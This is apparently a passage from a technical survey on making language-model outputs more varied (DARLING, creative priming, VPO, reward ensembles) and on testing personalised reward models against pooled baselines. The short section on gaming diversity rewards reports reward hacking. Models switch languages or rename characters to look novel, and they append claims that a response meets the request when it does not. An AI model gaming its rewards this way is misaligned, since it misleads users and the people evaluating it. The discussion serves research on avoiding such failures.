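The easiest way to get more varied outputs is to ask for them in the prompt. Jain and colleagues found that this works better when the instruction names the kind of difference that suits the task. General requests for variety are less reliable. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites two evaluations in which prompts for diversity often made responses more varied but worse.

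A developer can also ask for several answers in one reply, so that the model can take its earlier answers into account. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen models for three answers at a time and measured how differently the answers scored on a list of criteria. This raised the measure from 0.63 to 0.86 on a question-answering test but cut it from 0.91 to 0.18 on a maze puzzle. Subsequent training with a single fixed reward hardly changed either figure. This fits the researchers' view that asking for several answers allows variety but gives the model little incentive to provide it. They didn't test stories.

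Another option is to have a model write a different hint before each response. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B, generating 64 responses to each of the 100 open-ended prompts in NoveltyBench. The average distance in meaning between responses rose from 12.3 to 20.6 on a scale of 100, and a language-model judge rated their quality about the same. But the number of distinct ideas rose only from 18.1 to 20.0, which is within the margin of error.

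### Weaker optimisation and preference matching

Lowering the optimisation strength b preserves more of the base policy's variety, but also more of its mistakes. Suppose the base policy writes the plain, moderate and ornate openings 25% of the time each, and a muddled opening the other 25%. The pooled reward is 0.405 for the moderate opening M, 0 for the plain and ornate ones, and −1 for the muddled one. With b = 5, the best policy writes M 79% of the time and the muddled opening less than 0.1% of the time. With b = 1, M's share falls to 39%, but the muddled opening's share rises to about 10%.

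Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, change the penalty instead of its strength. Their method, preference matching, drops the usual comparison with the base policy and maximises the average of

r(x, y) − log π(y|x).

The second term is a bonus for responses that the policy rarely gives, and its average is the policy's Shannon entropy. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r(x, y)), so the odds between any two responses equal the odds in the Bradley–Terry model. If 51% of annotators prefer one of two responses, the policy gives that response 51% of the time. A policy trained on reward alone would always give the preferred response, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

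To derive the logarithm, let R(π) be the bonus for a response with probability π. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so r + R(π) + π·R′(π) must be the same for every response. For π to be proportional to exp(r), r must equal log π plus a constant. The bonus R(π) = −log π satisfies both conditions, and Xiao and colleagues show that any other solution differs only in terms that don't affect the result.

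With the three openings, preference matching gives M 43% of the time. The usual penalty with b = 1 gives the same result if the base policy writes each opening equally often. But if the base policy already writes M 80% of the time, the usual penalty raises that to 86%, while preference matching still gives 43%. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping ordinary training early can't fix this, because training moves the policy toward a biased target.

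Removing the base policy from the formula also removes what kept nonsense rare, and nonsensical strings of words vastly outnumber sensible ones. Xiao and colleagues therefore restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language. They tested this version on two models by measuring the KL divergence between the trained policy and the distribution implied by the reward. Preference matching ended closer to that distribution than standard RLHF did, with a divergence of 1.57 versus 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 0.68 versus 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. However, KL divergence doesn't measure whether readers preferred the results.

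Preference matching suits matters of taste but not matters of fact. If 70% of annotators prefer the summary with the correct notice period, preference matching gives the wrong period 30% of the time. Even for taste, it matches the share of people who rank each output first only if everyone has the same noisy preferences. Readers in the divided group have different preferences, with 40% putting the plain opening first and 20% putting M first.

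Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* that entropy also doesn't depend on the content of responses. Suppose a policy can write story A, a paraphrase of A, or story B. Entropy is highest when each has a probability of one third, although the reader then gets A or its paraphrase two thirds of the time. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add a penalty equal to the average similarity between two responses drawn from the policy. If A and its paraphrase have a similarity of 1 and B has a similarity of 0 to both, the penalty is 0.56 at equal thirds and 0.50 when A and its paraphrase together have a probability of one half. Their work is mainly theoretical and concerns reasoning, but the penalty applies to any responses whose similarity a developer can measure.

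### Rewarding differences within a batch

DARLING, the method that Li and colleagues propose, is a set-level reward, so a response's score depends on the other responses in its batch. It works as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. A classifier trained on human judgements decides which responses say essentially the same thing and puts those in one cluster.
3. Each response gets a diversity score, the share of the other responses that fall outside its cluster.
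4. The method multiplies this score by the quality score from an ordinary reward model.
5. Training raises the probability of responses whose product is above the batch average and lowers the probability of the rest.

Comparing each response with its batch in this way is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Developers often use it with quality scores alone.

Suppose each story in a batch of four is scored by multiplying its quality by the fraction of the other stories that differ from it. Three stories are nearly identical, with a quality of 0.9, and one is distinct, with a quality of 0.8. Each near-copy scores 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, while the distinct story scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The near-copies would rank higher on quality alone. If the distinct story had a quality of only 0.2, it would score 0.2, which is still below the near-copies' 0.3.

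Protection against poor stories depends on batch size. With seven near-copies and one poor story, each near-copy scores 0.9 × 1/7 ≈ 0.13, and the poor story scores higher. Its diversity score falls as it becomes more common, which keeps it from replacing the others. If we ignore the penalty for leaving the base policy and train until both stories have the same average score, each story's share is its quality divided by the sum of the two qualities. Stories of quality 0.9 and 0.8 then have shares of 53% and 47%, while stories of quality 0.9 and 0.2 have shares of 82% and 18%. If the model can also write two more good stories of quality 0.8, the three good stories each average about 0.55 and the poor one disappears. A diversity reward therefore works best when the model already has several good ideas.

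The product also requires positive quality scores. If a response has a quality of −1, being more distinct lowers the product. Albalak and colleagues avoid this in a simpler method of their own by passing the quality score through a logistic function.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. Language models judged the results. The table shows win rates on creative-writing prompts, ratings on EQ-Bench, a separate creative-writing test, and the number of distinct responses per prompt on NoveltyBench.

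| Model | Training | Win rate | EQ-Bench | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None added | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B | Quality only | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B | None added | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B | Quality only | 89.7% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B | DARLING | 91.2% | 1531 | 4.26 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the smaller model's variety, whereas DARLING kept it. DARLING also made the larger model more varied than before.

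The diversity score's effect on quality is less clear. GRPO normally divides each batch's scores by their standard deviation, which can turn tiny, meaningless differences into large ones. DARLING leaves out that step. When the researchers also left it out of quality-only training for the smaller model, the creative-writing win rate rose to 68.1%, almost the same as DARLING's, while the number of distinct responses rose only to 2.28. So the extra variety comes from the diversity score, but on this test most of the extra quality comes from leaving out the division.

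Adding the quality and diversity scores gave a win rate of 69.2% and 5.23 distinct responses, about as good as multiplying them. The main advantage of multiplying is that the developer doesn't have to put the scores on a common scale or choose a weight for each.

### How a model can game a diversity reward

A model can raise its diversity score without giving the reader anything new. Li and colleagues tried measuring diversity by the share of a response's four-word sequences that appeared in no other response. On mathematics problems, the model learned to switch languages or add remarks about how hard the problem was. In fiction, it could raise its score by renaming the characters and changing the weather while keeping the plot.

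The classifier is harder to fool, but one of Li and colleagues' examples raises doubts about it. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need the reasoning. The 70-billion-parameter Llama answers "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, its four answers are Fossil, Coach, Bellroy and Bellroy again, each with a paragraph of reasons. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, even though the user had said they didn't need any.

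Models can game the quality score too. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Writing-Zero* that writing models trained with RLHF often append long explanations of how well the response meets the request, even when the response fails to meet it. To address this, they use a reward model that writes a critique of two responses before scoring them. During training, it compares each response with another drawn at random from the same batch. The comparison still measures quality, so a developer would need to combine it with a diversity score to encourage variety.

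Because either score can go wrong, the final test should rely on measures not used in training. People should also read several responses side by side, since a trick that looks like variety in one response may be obvious when ten are compared.

### Varying the starting point

Albalak and colleagues object to rewarding creative responses directly because this makes them more common and so less novel. Their alternative, creative priming, trains only a model that writes hints. For each prompt, this model writes eight hints, and a second, fixed model writes eight responses to each hint. The reward for a hint is the product of several scores between 0 and 1. Only one of these measures the quality of the responses. The others measure how far the responses are from what the fixed model originally wrote, how much they vary within a hint and between hints, and how useful and varied the hints are.

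The researchers compared creative priming with DARLING and with a simpler method that multiplies each response's quality by its average distance in meaning from the rest of the batch. All the methods started from Qwen3-8B. In the table, "distinct" is the number of different ideas among 64 responses, and "distinct, good and new" counts only ideas from responses that pass a quality threshold and differ enough from the original model's. The last three rows show versions trained with an added reward for departing from the original model's responses.

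| Method | Quality | Distinct | Distinct, good and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5 | 18.1 | – |
| Quality × distance | 87.5 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| Creative priming | 88.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| Quality × distance, with departure reward | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING, with departure reward | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming, with departure reward | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

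Creative priming leads clearly on the last measure, which suits a search for ideas the original model wouldn't produce. A writer who wants ten different openings may care more about the middle column. Creative priming without the departure reward has no clear lead over the simpler method there, since each figure has a margin of error of more than three. DARLING scores about the same as the original model, as it did with the smaller Llama, so it appears to preserve variety more reliably than it increases it.

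Creative priming also samples 64 responses per prompt during training, while the simpler method samples eight. To check whether this explained the difference, Albalak and colleagues increased the simpler method's batch size while keeping the departure reward. Batches of 32 brought it closer to creative priming, but at 64 its quality fell to 69.1 and its distinct ideas to 24.5.

The same hints worked with four commercial models that were not part of the training. Albalak and colleagues report 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct responses, with slightly higher quality. A developer who can't retrain a model could therefore use the method, but would need to generate a hint for each response.

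The claim that hints teach a process instead of particular ideas is less convincing. In one example, the prompt is about what a time traveller notices first. The hint gives an object that shouldn't exist in that era, "a hand-carved wooden tablet glowing with blue light". The response describes a hand-carved obsidian tablet with pulsing strands of metal, so the hint supplied most of the idea. The hint-writing model could also start repeating a few ideas, which is presumably why its reward includes variety among hints.

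### Several criteria and a set of answers

Vector policy optimisation (VPO), Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' method, uses several rewards to decide which differences are worth having. The model writes a set S of three answers in one reply, and each answer gets a score on every criterion. The method then draws many random sets of weights w for the criteria, finds the answer in S with the highest weighted score under each, and averages those highest scores:

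R(S) = average over w of [the largest w · r(x, y) among the answers y in S].

Suppose one shared reward gives the plain opening a score of 2, the moderate one 1.2 and the ornate one 0, while a second gives them 0, 1.2 and 2. Suppose also that every way of dividing weight between the two rewards is equally likely.

| Set of answers | Reward for the set |
|---|---|
| Three plain | 1.00 |
| Three moderate | 1.20 |
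| Two plain, one moderate | 1.36 |
| Two plain, one ornate | 1.50 |
| One of each | 1.52 |

The reward uses the largest score in each set, so an answer adds to it by being best under some weights, but not by repeating another answer. If the model gave only one answer and the weights varied at random, the rewards would average into a single reward, and the moderate opening would score highest.

An answer that isn't the best under any weights also adds nothing. If the moderate opening scored 0.9 on both rewards, either the plain or the ornate one would beat it under every set of weights, so VPO would give the model no incentive to produce it. Some readers might still love it, because taste needn't be a weighted sum of the developer's criteria.

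VPO did well when users could search through many answers. On the question-answering test, the best of 30 answers scored 0.83 after VPO and 0.73 after ordinary GRPO. On mazes, VPO scored 0.59 and GRPO 0.43, but the original model scored 0.71, so both kinds of training made the model worse with that many attempts. On a programming test, GRPO was better when the model had only one attempt.

The researchers also trained a single-answer model that took the weights as an input, which is one way to serve users with different tastes. On mazes, the model learned to ignore the weights and gave much the same answer for all of them. This is one experiment on one kind of puzzle, but it shows that a policy may not use the information it receives about a user.

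Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues didn't test VPO on fiction. On UltraFeedback, a general dataset of responses to users' requests, the five criteria agreed so closely that they acted almost as a single reward, and VPO did no better than methods that used only one reward. A developer who wants varied stories from VPO would need rewards that favor different stories, such as one for suspense and one for lyricism.

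### Ensembles that reproduce a split

VPO's criteria needn't correspond to anybody's taste. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead choose rewards whose disagreements match the disagreements among people. (Halpern and some of the same colleagues later wrote the survey of social choice and alignment.)

A reward ensemble has k reward functions with weights that add up to 1. It is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the reward functions that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer that response. Its error e is the average squared difference between this weight and this share, over pairs of responses drawn from the base policy.

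In the three-openings example, a single reward that ranks M first predicts that everyone prefers M to each of the others, but only 60% do. It also has to rank either the plain opening P or the ornate opening O above the other, although people are evenly split between them. The single reward's error is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.25)/3 = 0.19. Four rewards that match the annotators' four rankings, weighted 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, have no error.

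At most 1/(4e) rewards, rounded up, are enough for an error of e. If k people are picked at random and each person's reward function gets a weight of 1/k, the share of them who prefer y to y′ has variance p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share in the whole population. This variance is at most 1/(4k), so the expected error is too, and at least one choice of k people must do that well. The error is therefore at most e once k reaches 1/(4e). An error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical miss of ten percentage points, takes at most 25 rewards however large the population.

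The proof shows that such an ensemble exists, but a developer doesn't know people's reward functions and so can't build it this way. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding an ensemble with no error is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with every percentage known. They therefore use an approximate method that adds one reward at a time:

1. Fit a reward to the observed shares of annotators, not to majority verdicts.
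2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the observed share.
3. Fit a new reward to these remaining errors.
4. Add it to the ensemble, readjust all the weights and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the first reward ranks the openings M, P, O. It overstates the support for M over P and O, and for P over O, so the next reward should rank them O, P, M. Combining the two rewards with weights of 0.57 and 0.43 reduces the error from 0.19 to about 0.002. Neither reward ranks P first, although 40% of readers like it best.

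An ensemble can match every pairwise share and still misrepresent people's favourites. For example, it could give a weight of 0.3 to each of the two rankings that start with M, and 0.2 to each of the two that end with M. Every pairwise share would be correct, but M would be ranked first 60% of the time instead of 20%. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and asking people to choose the best of three options is one way round it.

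### Removing outliers

A calibrated ensemble might include a reward for something most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues give each reward a disagreement score, which is the chance that it and a randomly chosen person prefer different responses in a random pair. An outlier is a reward whose score exceeds

β × (the lowest score any reward could have) + (β + 1)·√e,

where the developer chooses β. They prove that outliers have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1), and that a developer can remove them all while keeping the error below (√e + 1/(β − 1))².

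The guarantee is weak when people often disagree. Suppose e is 0.01 and β is 3. In one of the researchers' datasets, an average of 84% of annotators sided with the majority, so even the best reward would disagree with a random annotator about 16% of the time. A reward would then have to disagree with people more than 88% of the time to count as an outlier. In another dataset the majority averaged 63%, which puts the threshold above 100%, so no reward could count as an outlier. The error after removal could also be as high as 0.36, which is worse than the single reward's error in the three-openings example. A developer who worries about extreme rewards should read the outputs those rewards score highly and apply the same safety limits to every policy.

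### Experiments with ensembles

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight rewards, each based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Pairs | Average judgements per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

Reward models made the judgements in PersonalLLM, and people made those in the other three datasets. On new prompts from all four datasets, ensembles of two to four rewards had a lower error than the best possible single reward that votes for one response in each pair. Using more than about six rewards brought little further improvement. The rewards in each ensemble also ranked new responses differently from one another, though their rankings were more similar on the Reddit summaries.

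The comparison understates what a single reward can do. A Bradley–Terry reward predicts what percentage of people will prefer each output in a pair, and it fits the three-openings example exactly. A developer who only wants to know how people's preferences will split may not need an ensemble. The advantage of an ensemble is that each of its rewards gives a consistent ranking that the developer can use to train a separate policy.

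Calibration is also hard to measure accurately with few annotators. If 60% of people prefer a response and four annotators judge it, chance adds an average of 0.06 to the measured squared error, even for a perfect ensemble.

### Showing, choosing or sampling

Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use a set of policies when each reward has its own. The system can show a response from each policy or combine the responses into one answer. It can let the user choose a policy. Or it can pick a policy at random for each request, with probability proportional to its weight.

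Suppose the ensemble reproduces the four annotators' rankings, and strong training makes each policy write the opening its reward function ranks highest. Let a first choice be worth 1 to a reader, a second choice 0.6 and a last choice 0. A slate of the three openings gives every reader their first choice, though they have to read all three. Letting users choose a policy also gives them their first choice if they know which policy suits them. The method fits the rewards without data on who made each choice, so somebody has to describe what each policy does before users can choose sensibly.

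Sampling produces P 40% of the time, M 20% and O 40%. Readers get 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 if everyone gets M. The outputs reflect the population's tastes, but each reader often gets an opening meant for someone else. Sampling suits a reader who enjoys all three styles, or a project that needs a varied collection more than it needs to please any one person.

In this example, sampling from the ensemble still can't yield ten different openings, because its policies produce only three in total. Ensembles preserve differences between tastes, but each policy's outputs can still become repetitive within a single taste.

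Halpern and colleagues haven't tested any of these uses with readers. They examined the rewards by ranking samples from an existing model and didn't train the separate policies. They also warn that reproducing the population's split may be the wrong aim on sensitive questions, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer.

### When a diversity term is enough

If one reader would be glad to see all the responses, a single quality reward with a diversity term is enough. Training with this term requires no information about the reader, and the model can produce more kinds of story than there are rewards in an ensemble.

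Rewarding variety doesn't help a reader who wants only one of those kinds. Suppose DARLING uses the three openings' Borda scores as their quality, counts each style as different and trains until all three earn the same average score. It then gives P 27% of the time, M 45% and O 27%. A reader who loves plain prose gets an average value of 0.55, less than the 0.6 they would get from M every time, because much of the variety comes from ornate openings they don't want.

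If the developer uses that reader's own values as the quality score, the same method gives P 63% of the time, M 38% and O never, and the reader's average value rises to 0.85. The diversity term then varies the output within the reader's taste. This requires a reward function for the reader, or for people like them, fitted to choices that the developer can attribute to particular people.

The developer can also decide which differences count as variety. If a classifier compared plots and ignored prose style, only the reader's reward would shape the style, so ten openings could all be written plainly and still begin different stories.

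## Testing whether extra rewards help

A personalised model can beat a pooled one without having learned anything about its users. It usually has more parameters, and its developers may have spent longer tuning it. A fair test therefore includes comparisons that could show that the added rewards don't help.

### What to compare the personalised model with

The simplest baseline is a pooled reward model of equal size, trained on the same data and tuned with the same effort. If the personalised model has ten shared reward functions, the pooled model can also have ten, with one set of weights for everyone.

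Another baseline adds the user's profile, or some of their past choices, as text to the input of this pooled reward. The reward must also be trained with such text. If this baseline predicts choices as well as the personalised model does, the developer can keep one reward function and store a paragraph about each user instead of fitting weights.

The most revealing control is to shuffle the annotator identifiers at random and retrain the personalised model. Each identifier covers as many comparisons as before, but they come from different people, so the model fits each test user's weights to other people's choices. This model has the same size and training as the real personalised model but cannot learn individual preferences. If people choose their own topics, the identifiers should be shuffled only within each topic. Otherwise the real model might do better only because a user's weights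 were fitted to choices between ghost stories and then tested on more ghost stories.

Suppose the pooled reward predicts 65% of test choices correctly, the personalised model 68% and the shuffled model 67%. One of the three extra percentage points comes from information about the user. The other two come from the larger model or its training, and the developer could probably get them more easily by improving the pooled reward.

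A quicker control is to swap the fitted weights between users without retraining the model. This shows whether the model relies on the weights, but not whether they improve on the pooled reward. Weights fitted to someone who loves ornate prose will mispredict the choices of someone who loves plain prose, so the swap might cut accuracy from 65% to 55% even if the pooled reward also scores 65%.

A one-point gap in accuracy is hard to measure. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share d of the n test comparisons, the standard error of the gap is about √(d/n). With d at 10%, that is 0.7 points for 2,000 comparisons and 0.35 points for 8,000, so a one-point gain on the smaller test couldn't be distinguished from chance. The real error is larger because a model with a wrong estimate of someone's taste will get many of their choices wrong. The developer can account for this by resampling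 whole users instead of single comparisons, and should also repeat the training several times.

### Why pooled accuracy can't decide

In the three-openings example, a pooled reward can predict at most 57% of choices. It does this by always predicting the majority choice, which is right 60% of the time for M against P, 60% for M against O and 50% for P against O. These figures are the same whether the annotators are divided or noisy. A user-level reward that matched each annotator's ranking could predict every choice in the divided group. The limit stays at 57% in the noisy group, because everyone there has the same rewards and knowing who is choosing doesn't help.

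A pooled accuracy of 57% could therefore leave 43 points to gain or none at all. Repeating questions to the same people narrows this down. If people give the same answer a share a of the time, and their answers are independent, the best possible accuracy for a model that knew everything about them lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

The lower limit holds because predicting a person's more frequent answer is right at least as often as repeating their last answer. The upper limit applies if all the pairs are equally uncertain. In the divided group, a and both limits are 100%. In the noisy group, a averages 51.3% over the three pairs, so the ceiling is between 51% and 58%.

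With real data, a self-agreement rate of 82% would put the accuracy ceiling between 82% and 90%, well above a pooled reward with 65% accuracy. A better pooled reward might close part of that gap, and a user-level reward fitted to ten comparisons won't come close to the ceiling. If people agreed with themselves only 55% of the time, the ceiling would be at most 66%, one point above the pooled reward, and the developer could stop there.

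### New users, small samples and badly served groups

The people in the final test shouldn't have contributed any data to the shared reward functions. Each of them supplies some comparisons for fitting their weights and others for testing the result. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a strict version of this to writing style. The researchers trained a reward model on 63 authors and tested it on five others. They also tested it on blogs, interviews and chat logs, three genres they had kept out of training. A developer of a fiction model could likewise fit a reader's weights to thrillers and test them on ghost stories, to see whether the model has learned the reader's taste in prose or in plots.

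Five authors are too few to support a general claim, even if each one supplies many pairs of texts. If the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across authors is ten points, the average over five authors has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

The developer should also report accuracy at several numbers of comparisons per user, such as 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50. With no comparisons, the personalised model should do about as well as the pooled reward, and with only a few it may do worse. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a personalisation method, warns that a reward model trained only on a user's past feedback may overfit that feedback and exaggerate the user's preferences. Each accuracy figure should cover the same users, because people who leave 50 comparisons may differ from people who leave five.

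The results also need a breakdown by group, as the MaxMin-RLHF experiments showed. Picking out the worst-served users after the test is misleading, because if a model's true accuracy is 65% for every user and each has 20 test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth will average about 46% by chance alone. The developer can avoid this by choosing the groups in advance, or by finding the worst-served users with half of the test data and measuring their accuracy on the other half.

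### Published comparisons with a pooled reward

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared several personalised methods with pooled rewards on three datasets, testing on users kept out of training. TL;DR contains judgements of summaries, with two simple kinds of stylistic preference. PRISM contains people's choices in real conversations with AI assistants. In Pref-LaMP, which they built, the task is to identify which of two titles a researcher gave to an abstract. The table shows how often each reward predicted the right choice.

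| Reward | TL;DR | PRISM | Pref-LaMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 73.7% | 64.5% | 85.0% |
| Pooled, averaged over the words of a response | 38.7% | 59.2% | 84.7% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 56.5% | 65.6% |
| LoRe, training weights and shared functions in turn | – | 60.3% | 85.0% |
| PAL | 87.0% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 62.7% | 51.5% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.3% | 43.6% |

On TL;DR, PAL and LoRe beat the pooled reward by 13 and 9 points. On PRISM, every personalised method did worse than the pooled reward, and on Pref-LaMP only one version of LoRe matched it. New users supplied about 100 comparisons each on TL;DR and fewer than 15 on PRISM, including those used for testing. These results fit the expectation that personalisation works best with a few clear types of taste and plenty of data, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to prove it.

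The study's main text reports a larger lead for the pooled reward on PRISM, with 77.9% against 52.8% to 74.3% for the personalised methods. Those figures use one test choice from each of 139 people, so each has a sampling error of about four points. The table above uses the full test set, where the pooled reward leads the best personalised method by only 1.8 points. The choice of pooled reward affects the comparison just as much, since the version that averages over words would have lost to four of the five personalised rewards in the table.

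Pref-LaMP is also an odd test of personal taste because the wrong title belongs to a different abstract on a similar topic. A reward function can often score the right title higher based on how well it fits the abstract, without any information about the author. That probably explains why the pooled rewards did so well.

Rezk and colleagues give several reasons why earlier papers reported better results for personalisation. Some left out a non-personalised baseline. LoRe's published code doesn't reproduce its reported results on PRISM. PReF's version of PRISM replaced people's choices with those of GPT-4o-mini, which played 50 users for every pair of responses and so produced much denser data than real people do. The new tests are also somewhat unfair to the old methods, because the reward models had at most half a billion parameters and the second version of LoRe lacked the existing reward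 model that the original started from. Kang reasonably calls the evidence for personalised methods mixed, and this certainly justifies requiring a pooled baseline.

### Can a reward use what it knows about a user?

Personalized RewardBench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, pairs responses that follow a user's rubric with responses that avoid it. The top score was 76%, but the models compared had no information about the user, so their scores are only a baseline and don't show that personalisation fails.

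Human raters saw a clear difference between the paired responses. They scored those that followed the rubric at 4.84 to 4.93 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs, and the others at 1.44 to 1.49. But a simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of 150 words such as "the" and "of" picked the right response 61% to 65% of the time. Several of the reward models tested did little better than this classifier, though Ma and colleagues take its result as evidence against a stylistic shortcut.

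The benchmark also has only one question per user, so a developer can't use it to compare personal weights with a written profile. The researchers could test VPL and PAL only by rebuilding them to read text about the user instead of learning from that user's comparisons. The rebuilt PAL's accuracy ranged from 49% to 57% with the larger Llama model, which is weak evidence of how well the original works.

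Even when a prompt states what the user wants, reward models often miss it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 tasks, varying in qualities such as formality, length and technicality. They then wrote a prompt for each response that only that response should suit. For the task of defining armed robbery, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

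Among 24 reward models and language-model judges, the best chose the intended response over a rival 70.0% of the time. When choosing among all four responses, the best picked the intended one 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model that was most accurate on pairs did slightly worse on writing tasks, scoring 67.7% on pairs and 45.2% on sets of four. It ranked the four responses identically for three paraphrases of the same prompt only 58% of the time, and the judge that was most accurate on sets of four did so only 16% of the time.

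Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so these figures don't measure how well rewards serve real users. They are still relevant to the baseline that gives a pooled reward the user's profile as text. If that baseline does badly, the reward may be bad at following written preferences. The developer can check this with a few dozen prompts that state an obvious preference, such as "in a plain style", before concluding that users need their own weights.

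### From better scores to better text

A reward that predicts choices well may still be useless for generating text. Rezk and colleagues tested this with reward-guided decoding, which scores each possible next word or part of a word by adding a multiple of the reward to the log-probability under the base policy. They measured how often this combined score favoured the response a user had chosen. On TL;DR and PRISM, the methods' rankings by this measure were only weakly correlated with their rankings by reward accuracy. Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, was between 0.08 and 0.31.

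They then had models write titles for the Pref-LaMP abstracts and used ROUGE-1 to measure how many words these shared with the original titles. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the titles scored 45.5 without any reward and 46.0 with either the pooled reward or LoRe, although the pooled reward had been 19 points more accurate. Putting eight of the user's most relevant past choices in the prompt raised the score to 48.9. The smallest model gained nothing from such examples, but developers using larger ones should try adding them before training any personal rewards.

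These results cover only guided decoding, which has to score unfinished responses. Most reward models were not trained to do that, so a reward that fails there may still work when used to choose among finished responses.

The experiment also shows why the reward used to produce text can't be used to evaluate it. The pooled reward was higher for the titles it had guided than for the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, but the ROUGE-1 score rose by half a point.

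Ma and colleagues tested finished responses. They used each of six reward models to choose the best of 16 samples and to train a small policy by reinforcement learning. A larger language model then judged how well the results met each user's rubric. Across the six models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the judged quality of the text was 0.26 for choosing samples and 0.37 for training. Both were higher than the correlations for two older benchmarks, which were between 0.03 and 0.14.

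Six models are too few to support the claim that the benchmark predicts performance accurately. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlations also depend heavily on one small model, which had the lowest benchmark accuracy but produced the second-best text by both methods. Leaving it out would raise them to 0.70 and 0.90. A developer choosing between two rewards should therefore compare the text that results from each, even if one is clearly ahead on a benchmark.

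Three of the same researchers, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), looked more closely at choosing among samples in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. For tasks that included writing headlines and tweets and answering questions, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model given the user's profile. They scored the responses by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a response shares, in order, with what the user actually wrote. Always picking the highest-scoring sample gives the largest gain possible from selection. The best of four general reward models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, achieved less than a quarter of that gain on every dataset, even though it was given the same profile.

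The researchers then trained a ranker with only a few million parameters to predict ROUGE-L scores from the generator's internal representations of the prompt, the profile and the response. It beat the general reward models on all nine datasets. But when they trained one of the larger reward models on the same task, that model beat the ranker on all nine. So most of the ranker's advantage over the general models came from its training data, and comparing it only with models not trained on the task would have overstated the benefit of its design. The ranker could also have learned what tweets or headlines look like in general. Testing it with another user's profile would show how much it relies on the right one.

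The study also breaks down the scores by how much each user had written. On tweets, scores rose from 0.41 for users with fewer than ten past items to 0.48 for those with a hundred or more, though the top group contained fewer than ten people. The prompt included only three past items, however many the user had, so a longer history could help only by providing better items to choose from. Users who write more may also be more predictable.

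ROUGE-L is a weak measure of what people like. Suppose a user wrote "The rain stopped at noon." The sentence "The rain stopped at nothing" scores 0.8 because it shares four of the five words in the same order, while "By midday it was dry" scores 0 although it means nearly the same thing. ROUGE-L and BLEU, which also measures shared wording, gave the same response the top score in only 12% to 37% of the sets. Ma, Zhang and Zhao leave testing style with human readers to future work.

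### Testing fiction with readers

Shared wording is even less useful for judging fiction, because a reader can love an opening they would never have written. People have to judge the results, and should judge quality and variety separately. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) warns that choosing a model by its highest reward can favour one that keeps producing near-identical sentences.

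Both judgements require several samples per prompt. Each system could write ten openings for every prompt, and readers could rate single openings without knowing which system wrote them. Other readers could then read all ten together and group those that share the same idea. All the systems need the same number of samples, because more samples contain more ideas. The developer also has to decide in advance whether a change of plot, voice or setting counts as a different idea.

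Ranking systems by a single average can put the wrong one first. Suppose one system writes ten versions of the same opening, and readers would accept nine. Another writes ten different openings, and readers would accept six. The first has the higher average quality, but it gives a writer only one usable idea, compared with six from the second.

Readers should judge variety among the outputs meant for one person. If a personalised system always gives one reader the same plain opening and another the same ornate one, its pooled outputs look varied even though each reader only ever sees one opening.

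Developers should also compare an ensemble or diversity reward with simpler ways of getting variety. They can train with the pooled reward at several optimisation strengths, or ask for different openings in the prompt, and plot quality against variety for each version. The added rewards help only if they give more variety at the same quality, or higher quality at the same variety, than these simpler methods do.

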